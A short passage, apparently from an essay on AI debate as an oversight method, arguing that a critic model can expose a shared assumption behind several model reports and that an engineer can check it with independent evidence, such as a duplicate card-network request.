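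A defender of debate can reply that the critic can attack the combined conclusion as well as its parts. The critic could win by naming the assumption most of the reports depend on, which the engineer could then test. That would be a much better use of her two days than reading more reports. If no model questions the assumption, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as a trial where she sends the card network the same request twice and checks the customer's statement.
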